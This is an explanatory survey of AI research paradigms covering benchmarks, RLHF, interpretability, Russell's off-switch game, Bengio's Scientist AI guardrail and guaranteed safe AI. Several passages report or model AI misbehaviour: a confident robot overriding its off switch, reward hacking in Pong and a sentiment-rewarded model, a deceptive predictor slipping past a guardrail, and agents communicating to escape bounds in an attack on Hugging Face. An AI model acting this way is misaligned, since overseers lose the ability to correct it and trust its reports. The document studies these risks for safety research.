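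Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks. He accepts the usual complaints, including that they invite gaming and give large companies an advantage, but asks why they have worked so well despite this. He answers that a model's score on one dataset does little to predict its score on another, but the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well. The best models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, were largely the best on ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

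This is good evidence that researchers were not just learning the quirks of one collection of photographs. But the ImageNot experiment compared neural networks only with one another, so it cannot show that they would beat other methods on a different kind of test. ImageNot was also the same size as ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test Dotan and Milli's point about smaller datasets.

Hardt himself thinks that rankings of language models are less reliable. These models train on much of the internet, so one may do better simply because it has seen more material like the test. He recommends giving every model the same practice data before comparing them. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can then change which model leads. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's places on three tests, and the lowest total wins. Model X comes first on two tests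 and second on the third, behind Y, so X wins by 4 to 5. Then two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tests but finish between Y and X on the third. X's total rises to 6 and Y's stays at 5, so Y now leads, although neither model has changed.

Despite the problems with rankings, the dominant approach has made real progress, and no rival has produced anything comparable. DeepSeek's gains in mathematics were large, and Lotfi and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on most leading benchmarks, which were largely saturated. They cite a study of 60 language-model benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues (2026) that found saturation to be the norm. METR's finding that agents could complete some tasks that take people weeks is stronger evidence, because such tasks are closer to paid work than exams are.

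### Whose terms?

A supporter of one of those rivals could reply that researchers have measured performance by the incumbent's own standards. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award for earlier work on support vector machines, and in their acceptance speech they compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun answered that keeping to methods with a good theory and ignoring ones that work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. Koch and Peterson quote both sides. No benchmark could settle the disagreement, because it was about whether a good benchmark score is enough.

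But the advantages of an incumbent cannot explain how deep learning took the lead, only what happened afterwards. In 2012 neural networks were the challenger. Support vector machines had looked stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, but AlexNet beat its rivals on the benchmark they used.

For that later period, the best test would be to give a rival approach the same amount of work and see whether it catches up. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe something close to this within deep learning. When transformers began to outperform other networks at image recognition, many people credited their design. Researchers then gave an older convolutional network some of the same engineering improvements, and it became competitive with transformers on large image datasets. Fishman and Hancox-Li also report that in metric learning, where a network learns to judge how similar two things are, more than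 a decade of apparent progress nearly disappeared once researchers accounted for the newer methods' extra computing.

These results suggest that a type of network can owe a good part of its lead to the effort people have put into it. Nobody has run the same experiment on a comparable scale for symbolic AI or Bayesian models. Fishman and Hancox-Li think the only way to find out how well they would do is to invest as much in them as in neural networks. On present evidence, neural networks lead on merit, but their lead over other approaches is probably wider than it would be if researchers had divided their efforts more evenly.

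### A majority of doubters

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

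The field kept scaling although most of those surveyed did not believe it would lead to general intelligence. This is not necessarily a sign of lock-in, because a researcher can doubt that deep learning will ever produce general intelligence and still think it is the best tool available. Academics may also be more sceptical of scaling than people in companies because they cannot afford to do it.

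Results since the survey count against anyone who expected progress to stall soon. Whether they count against the majority's actual answer depends on what "current approaches" includes. The gains of 2025 and 2026 came from larger models and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. If such reinforcement learning was already a current approach in early 2025, the doubters now look too pessimistic, although there is no agreed test for general intelligence to settle the question. If it was an addition, they were right that scaling text prediction alone would not be enough. Either way, companies added an old technique to their existing networks, and the doubts did not lead them to a different kind of system.

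François Chollet, a deep learning researcher and critic of scaling, told Koch and Peterson that the field would explore new directions once it had "run out of steam with the current approach". He thought returns had been diminishing for years, but companies kept going because a few billion more dollars could always buy some improvement. If he is right, people who want a new direction may have to wait a long time for a crisis.

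### What it would cost to leave

Investment is the most obvious measure of lock-in. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, while the US government spent just over $6 billion on AI research. The large companies' spending has since grown many times over.

These totals exaggerate the cost of leaving the dominant approach in one respect. A company cannot recover money it has already spent, whichever method it uses next, so it should ignore that money when choosing a method, but managers often don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists sunk costs and organisational routines among the factors that often contribute more to lock-in than technical superiority does. A company could also reuse much of what it has bought, because buildings, power supplies and graphics processors can serve any method that consists mostly of parallel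 arithmetic.

The totals also leave out disadvantages of working on other methods that do not appear in a company's accounts. Fishman and Hancox-Li imagine someone who wants to develop a Bayesian image classifier. That person has fewer software tools, fewer colleagues to ask and less sense of what might work than someone who uses neural networks, and each year of work on neural networks widens the gap. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, observes that a dominant type of network also influences educational programmes and industry standards, as well as research priorities. Students who learn only one method will naturally notice problems that suit it.

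How hard it would be to switch therefore depends on how much a new approach would replace. A safer system that discarded neural networks would have to do without most of these tools and skills, and might also need different chips. One that kept neural networks and changed only what they are trained to do could use nearly all of the existing tools and skills, as DeepSeek did with its text predictor. Chips are no great obstacle to that kind of change. A bigger obstacle is that customers and benchmarks reward finished tasks, so a model that stops to ask what people want, or declines to act, may score worse.

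Most of the methods that stagnated after 2013 also minimise a loss function, so bringing one back would not solve this problem. The field could become more varied and still build systems around fixed objectives.

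## Which safety ideas has mainstream AI adopted, and why those?

Safety researchers have changed ordinary AI practice at least twice since deep learning became the dominant approach, both times without needing a new kind of system. The first change was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their behaviour. The second was interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, which grew from a small speciality into a field with its own workshops and investors.

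### Learning a goal from comparisons

RLHF addresses the delivery company's problem that its programmer could not say how bad an accident was. The managers could compare pairs of plans instead. If they prefer 100 parcels with no accidents to 105 with two, the penalty for an accident must be more than 2.5 parcels. If they also prefer 120 parcels with four accidents to 100 with none, it must be less than 5. More comparisons would narrow the range without anyone having to write down a number.

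Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this idea to neural networks. An agent acts in a simulated world while a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns to maximise the reward it predicts. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

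$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability that the person picks the first clip is about 73 per cent. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training moves the totals closer together. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that a tenth of the answers were random. The model therefore never gave a choice a probability above 95 per cent.

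The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, wanted to give agents goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. They connected this to worries, including Russell's, about misaligned objectives, but they also said it would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could be used for. Others had trained systems on human ratings or rankings since at least 2011, in simpler settings. The 2017 work made the technique practical for deep learning by reducing the share of the agent's behaviour that people had to judge to less than 1 per cent.

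On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one that received the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score, because the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. The robotics results are less reliable than they look, because each result with human judges came from a single run and one of the researchers judged two of the tasks.

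When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. People therefore had to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changed.

### From robots to chatbots

Paul Christiano tried reinforcement learning from human feedback on a language model in mid-2017, but models were then too weak for the results to look promising. His colleagues at OpenAI finished a first version in 2019, and researchers later used the technique to train models to summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling. They argued that predicting the next word on a web page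 is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three steps. GPT-3 first learned to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, using another 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

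The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 also received a few examples of the task. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3, but it was no less biased. Many of the contractors had also supplied the training data, which would have skewed their judgements in InstructGPT's favour, but those who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. The contractors were still a small group, and Ouyang and colleagues say the method fits the model to that group's preferences rather than to human values in general.

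The training also made the model worse on some standard tests, an effect that safety researchers call an "alignment tax". The team greatly reduced this effect by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the last step of training. A company with competitors would have found the method harder to accept if the effect had stayed large.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies followed quickly. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's model. *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023), an October article in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that Cohere, which had been sceptical, was trying hard to hire engineers who could do RLHF. Anthropic talked more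 about its own method, Constitutional AI, but this also relied on a model trained with something like RLHF.

People also carried the technique between companies. Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager at OpenAI and a co-author of the 2017 paper, persuaded him to use real human judges from the start instead of simulated ones. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

### Looking inside the network

RLHF changes how a model behaves without explaining how it works. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the main attempt at an explanation began with a 2020 paper by Chris Olah's team at OpenAI, which made three claims it called speculative. The first is that networks contain "features", patterns of activity that stand for recognisable things. The second is that the weights connecting features form "circuits" that people can study. In a network that classifies photographs, for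 example, features for wheels and windows might feed into one for cars. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If these claims are right, an engineer could check how a network reached its answer, as programmers could with an expert system.

Olah co-founded Anthropic with Amodei in 2021, and mechanistic interpretability has grown a good deal since then. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, proposes a workshop at the ICML conference. It would be the third, after one at ICML in 2024 and one at NeurIPS in 2025 that drew more than 600 people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda for the field, has authors from MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne universities and from Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools.

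The financial figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates worldwide spending on this research at $50 million to $100 million a year. It also reports that Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and was valued at $1.25 billion by February 2026. Since one company's funding round equals the lower estimate of annual worldwide spending, the total is probably very rough. A valuation reflects what investors hope to earn, so it is weak evidence that anyone understands networks better.

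Interpretability appeals to researchers partly out of curiosity. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno point out that anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. Amodei adds commercial reasons. For example, lenders must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. Biologists would also like to know what a model has found in a set of DNA sequences. These are mostly benefits that interpretability could bring if it improves. Researchers disagree about how much to expect, and the third workshop's programme includes a debate between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" approaches.

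### Why these two

RLHF and interpretability both work on networks that have already been trained. OpenAI could apply RLHF to a model it already had, and interpretability researchers can study a finished model without asking its makers to change anything.

In a 2022 series of essays on "pragmatic AI safety", Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside advised safety researchers on how to influence machine learning. They argued that the field advances by raising scores on well-defined tasks. Theory gives machine learning researchers little guidance, so they try many things and keep whatever improves the score. Anyone who wants them to work on a safety problem should therefore begin by finding a good way to measure it. Methods may become useless when the field changes, as most hand-designed image features did after AlexNet, but datasets and trained people remain useful.

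Hendrycks and Woodside also thought about presentation. Hendrycks had already written a list of safety problems for academics with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The list did not fully discuss the risk of human extinction, because many of its readers would not have been receptive. Hendrycks counted the safety papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and found that they made up about 2 per cent of the total, but he and Woodside wanted more than 30 per cent.

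Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on human judgement, which mainstream AI researchers distrusted as a measure because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. A reward model avoids much of this problem. Once trained on people's judgements, it can score any answer immediately, and engineers can use familiar methods to raise the score. Christiano's team thus turned a vague goal into the kind of problem the field already knew how to solve.

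Hendrycks and Woodside warned that large models might soon transform reinforcement learning and make the safety research based on it obsolete. RLHF also survived this change. It began with simulated robots and Atari games, but became most useful once language models had replaced game-playing agents at the centre of the field.

Their other main advice was to check whether a safety method simply makes a system more capable. Better image classifiers, for example, tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images. A researcher could therefore claim progress on safety just by building a better classifier, so they recommended plotting both measures and looking for methods that beat the trend. They estimated that a classifier that followed the trend and made no mistakes would still score only about 88 per cent at noticing unfamiliar images, where guessing scores 50. The problem therefore also needed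 work of its own. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise warns that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that learning people's preferences would pass this test, since people prefer smarter models.

RLHF may have succeeded because it fit the existing approach and improved the product. Interpretability has so far clearly met only the first condition. Work on adversarial robustness, which tries to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model, is a similar case. Hendrycks and Woodside noted that almost none of it made models more accurate, yet it had become a respectable research topic with clear scores. Academics seem to take up a safety problem if they can measure it or find it interesting, while companies also want the work to improve their products.

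Readable reasoning supports the second half of this claim, since OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor even after researchers appealed for such reasoning to be preserved. These are only a few cases, and two were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how many equally convenient ideas were not adopted.

### Did human feedback make AI safer?

Some safety researchers wish RLHF had been less successful. Christiano answered them in 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks the simplest plausible way to make AI safe is to have people judge its actions, with help from other AI systems, and train it on those judgements. Before 2017 most researchers he spoke to considered this too expensive to be practical. He argued that somebody had to build a basic version before anyone could study how it fails or test improvements such as "debate", in which AI systems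 argue with each other before a human judge. He did not expect the basic version to be enough, because people are often bad at predicting consequences and a system might behave well only until it has a chance to do serious harm.

One commenter replied that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. It set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano thought that a free and convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF. He thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect, and that the public would soon have discovered what these models could do anyway.

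Christiano and his critic tried to agree on how much OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of advanced AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and his critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for the release as a whole, not just the contribution of RLHF. Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI had sped up advanced AI by a few days.

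OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the next with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the second version was a real but modest improvement, though the two may also have differed in their other training data. Because the earlier version already used human ratings, the comparison is about the reinforcement learning step and gives little evidence of how much human feedback helped overall.

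The InstructGPT results are less favourable to Christiano. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time to a baseline trained only on demonstrations. More importantly, a company saves a great deal of money if it can satisfy its customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size. Human feedback probably sped up commercial AI by more than a few days. But Christiano is right that others would have developed it before long, given the earlier research on human ratings and the demand for models that follow instructions.

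Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters because the research that depends on it can also start sooner. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to the commercial race, which also started sooner.

RLHF might also make the models themselves more dangerous. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed than one that only predicts text. It describes an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt. That reward measured sentiment, not human approval, but a model can exploit the gaps in any reward it is trained to maximise. Christiano doubted that an equally useful model trained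 by imitation would be safer, and he thought the question needed experiments.

In everyday use, InstructGPT invented fewer facts, which is a visible benefit to safety. It also gave researchers a working system whose failures they could study. It is much harder to tell whether the head start this gave safety research outweighed the time lost to faster commercial progress.

### Adding to a paradigm

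RLHF comes fairly close to passing the test for steering. Its developers intended companies to adopt it, safety was one of their main aims, and they probably brought it forward by some years. But they steered only a stage of training. The model still learned to maximise an objective, though that objective now came from people's judgements.

The delivery company example shows a problem that this leaves unsolved. If the drivers worked normal hours in every plan the managers compared, the managers' choices would contain no information about exhaustion, and a better planner might deliver 150 parcels by making the drivers work all night. Once the managers notice, they can compare more plans and retrain the planner, as Christiano's team did with its agents, but until then nothing would prompt the planner to check with them.

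Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of an assistance game, Russell and his co-workers' model of a machine that tries to satisfy a person whose goals it has to learn. In their version, the person could only compare clips of the agent's behaviour. The team trained several reward models and usually asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most, though in some tasks this made the results worse. The agent maximised the models' average, so their disagreement helped to choose questions during training but gave the agent no reason to hold back or check with anyone.

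A single team can add RLHF to a model that already works, and keep the old version if the new one disappoints. Replacing the objective framework would require a company to change much more. One reader objected that Hendrycks and Woodside were telling researchers they could make significant progress on safety without really changing what they do. Hendrycks and Woodside rejected this reading of their essays, but it fairly describes the safety ideas that mainstream AI has accepted so far.

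## What became of the attempts to build AI on a safer design?

Some researchers want to go further than human feedback and replace the underlying design of AI systems. In an assistance game, the machine is not given its goal and has to learn it from a person. Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing a goal. Guaranteed safe AI would operate only if a mathematical check showed that the risk was low enough. All three have able supporters and some funding, but companies have kept building agents that learn from rewards.

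### A machine that has to ask

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles behind Stuart Russell's alternative to giving machines fixed objectives. The machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from people's behavior. An assistance game formalizes these principles. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine does better if it watches the person and asks when it is unsure.

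Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues applied the idea to a robot with an off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot can act straight away and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer, which means that it leaves the switch alone and lets the person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4 (the figures are invented). The person knows which it is, and the robot does not. The three choices are then worth

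$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}&\quad 0.6\times 10+0.4\times(-20)=-2\\
\text{switch off:}&\quad 0\\
\text{defer:}&\quad 0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6
\end{aligned}
$$

If the action is bad, the person switches the robot off and avoids the loss. The robot therefore does best by deferring, even without a separate rule telling it to obey.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. The advantage of deferring over acting is 20 times the probability that the action is bad, because that is the average loss the person can prevent. The advantage is 8 when the probability is 0.4, 1 when it is 0.05, and only 0.2 when it is 0.01. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, and if waiting has even a small downside, it does better to act without asking.

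The result also requires the person to be at least somewhat rational. If the person makes the wrong decision in a fraction $e$ of cases, deferring is worth $6-14e$. At an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring is worth 4.6 and the robot should still do it, but above 43 per cent it does better to switch itself off. A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate. If it puts the probability of a bad outcome at only 0.05, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth $9.5-10.5e$, so it will override anyone who is wrong more than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

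A defender can rightly reply that overriding such a person does more good than harm on average if the robot's confidence is justified. But it may not be justified, because a machine can only learn about goals it has considered. If the delivery company's planner doesn't consider that drivers get tired, watching the manager will only make it more certain about the cost of accidents. It will then be confident but wrong, and by the same arithmetic it will have a reason to ignore the off switch.

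One remedy is to start the machine with a very wide range of possible goals. For years this was impractical, and most research on assistance games considered only a handful of goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tested the remedy on a much larger scale in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The player has a structure in mind, and the assistant has to work out what to build from what the player does. There are about $10^{400}$ possible structures.

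The researchers compared AssistanceZero with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each assistant helped the same simulated player, which had learned to imitate people, build structures that had not come up in training. AssistanceZero was more effective. It contributed about 27 per cent of the goal, while the player took about 158 actions, so the player still did most of the building.

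The experiment removes one objection, that a machine cannot cope with uncertainty about a realistic number of goals. But a Minecraft house has a definite final form, and every block the player places is a clue to it, whereas someone who asks for a fair divorce settlement may not have a definite result in mind. The experiment also tested whether an assistant can infer a goal, not whether a much more capable one would let people switch it off.

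Companies have had little reason to switch to this design. A chatbot trained with human feedback can already ask what a user means, without keeping track of the probability of every possible goal. That gives customers much of the everyday benefit of an assistance game, although it does not give the model Russell's reason to accept correction. The Minecraft environment built for AssistanceZero was deliberately kept small enough for academic laboratories to use, so it is not yet known what the method could do with a company's resources.

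### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the leaders of the deep learning revival, wants to avoid the risk of giving AI the wrong goals by building a system that has none. He and a dozen colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would help researchers by explaining and predicting things. It would also act as a guardrail, a separate system that checks what an AI agent is about to do. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

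*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would learn, starting by separating facts from claims. Measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts. The system would store almost everything else as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. This is meant to let it learn from people's writing without adopting their aims or mistakes.

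Suppose that 70 per cent of dietary supplements are safe. Makers of safe ones say so 99 per cent of the time, and makers of unsafe ones say so 80 per cent of the time (these figures are invented too). About 93 per cent of makers then call their product safe, and a model that imitates their writing will do the same. Bayes's rule gives a different answer to the question of whether a supplement is safe, given that its maker says it is:

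$$\frac{0.7\times 0.99}{0.7\times 0.99+0.3\times 0.8}\approx 0.74$$

Scientist AI should report 74 per cent. To calculate this, a component called the Explainer proposes possible reasons for each claim in ordinary sentences. One reason must always be that the claim is true. The Predictor, the central neural network, estimates how likely each reason is. People could read these sentences, much as they can read a reasoning model's chain of thought.

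The design also restricts what training may reward. A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas they may leave their money there if the system announces that the bank is sound. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to make the world easier to predict. Scientist AI trains only on a fixed collection of past data, never on the effects of its own answers. It is allowed to predict what would happen if people saw a forecast, but when several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

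Bengio and colleagues express this as a mathematical symmetry called consequence invariance. Swapping possible futures that share the same past and were equally likely beforehand should not change how training works, because training does not favour any of those futures. In one of their examples, published forecasts nudge a number up or down. A predictor with the symmetry could not push the number towards +5 from both above and below, since it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still push the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues concede that their requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

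A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. If $p_1$ is the predicted probability of a specified harm when the answer goes out and $p_0$ is the probability when it does not, the guardrail calculates

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1. An answer that raises the risk from 1 to 2 per cent has a $\Delta$ of 0.70 and goes out, while one that raises it from 1 to 3 per cent has a $\Delta$ of 1.12 and does not. The calculation assumes that silence is the safe choice, which it may not be in an emergency.

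### How much the safety theorem proves

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that had somehow acquired a goal could get past it by underestimating the danger. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

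Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many consistent false reassurances, which random errors would almost never produce. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

Neither number comes from a measurement. Good language models are also extraordinarily rare among random networks, yet training produces them, though in that case a training signal guides the search. The harder problem is that training can produce traits it does not directly reward, as it did with the video-game agent that ran past its coin. If the ability to deceive tends to come with general competence, $C$ could be very large. Bengio and colleagues recognise that danger could enter through features such as capability, but they assume in their theorem that this effect is limited. For now, the theorem is mainly useful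 for identifying what an experiment would have to measure.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes further than the paper. In the paper, competitive performance depends on separate assumptions, and the step that sorts facts from claims is a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built on top of the Predictor.

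Funding has grown much faster than the evidence. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the foundation Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In July 2026, the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources. That September, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

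Ministers from both countries presented the grant as a way to strengthen both AI safety and national control over AI. Their support may make LawZero less independent. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that the organisation chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from government and market pressure, but most of its money will now come from two governments.

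LawZero had no finished product by late 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic Canadian article, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The experiment on LawZero's research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a particular sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

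### Would agents win anyway?

The best-known objection to a system like Scientist AI predates the proposal. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool, like a map service that works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools. People are slow, so a trading program that waits for someone to approve each trade will lose money to one that trades by itself. Every company in the market then has a reason to stop requiring human approval.

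Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a cable with 1,024 sections has a fault in one of them, and each test shows whether the fault is to the left or the right. A system that chooses where to test can halve the range each time and find the fault in ten tests. A system limited to tests at random places will typically need hundreds. Choosing an experiment and deciding which calculation to spend time on are both actions, so a system that learns to make these choices well should also think better.

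The commercial half of this argument has held up well, since companies soon turned text predictors into agents. The evidence on learning is more mixed. GPT-3 learned a great deal from text it did not select, but reinforcement learning later made such models much better at mathematics.

Bengio and colleagues accept part of the argument. In their design, separate code handles searching and tool use, and people can inspect this code and the guardrail can stop it. LawZero also says that its current research includes adding agents to the system, which suggests that it does not expect a pure predictor to meet every need.

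Offering Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids some of the competition, since a company could keep its agents and add LawZero's system to monitor them. But checking every action takes time, and a guardrail has to be very reliable if agents repeatedly attempt harmful actions. If it misses one harmful action in 100, and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63 per cent. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could succeed more often than that. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of deliberate attempts to fool the Predictor for future work.

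In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the view that powerful agents are inevitable by arguing that society could get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of services instead. Each service would do one kind of job, such as translating a document or designing a component, within limits on its time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without any single system having an open-ended goal. Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow progress, because people can decide what to develop without approving every technical step.

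Drexler's picture fits much of the way companies sell AI. A customer asks for a bug fix or a report, and the agent stops when it has finished. However, the attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents given a bounded job will not necessarily use bounded methods. A supporter of Drexler could reply that those agents were not really bounded, because they had found a way to communicate. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the theory depends on the limits holding, which somebody has to demonstrate.

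### Proof before action

David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer known as davidad, wants to provide that kind of assurance with mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes systems with three components. A world model represents how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a quantitative guarantee, for example that the probability of an unacceptable result is below one in a million.

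A warehouse robot makes a simple example. Its world model might say that the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and detects an obstacle from one metre away. The specification is that it must always stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking $a$, it travels

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. At 2 metres per second that is 0.7 metres, and the distance is shorter at lower speeds, so the verifier can prove that the robot is safe up to that speed. On a wet floor the brakes might be only half as strong, and the robot would need 1.2 metres. A more cautious world model would allow for this and limit the speed to about 1.8 metres per second, so some of the safety comes at the cost of slower deliveries. A child who runs out from behind a shelf is not in either model, so neither proof covers the accident.

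Critics usually object that the same problem is larger for general systems. Engineers know roughly what to include for a warehouse, but nobody can write down everything that might matter when a chatbot advises millions of people, or define every kind of harm it could do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model only has to cover the effects relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible. This reply works best for narrow tasks with measurable risks, so the approach suits Drexler's services better than a general assistant.

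Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, hired Dalrymple to try the idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

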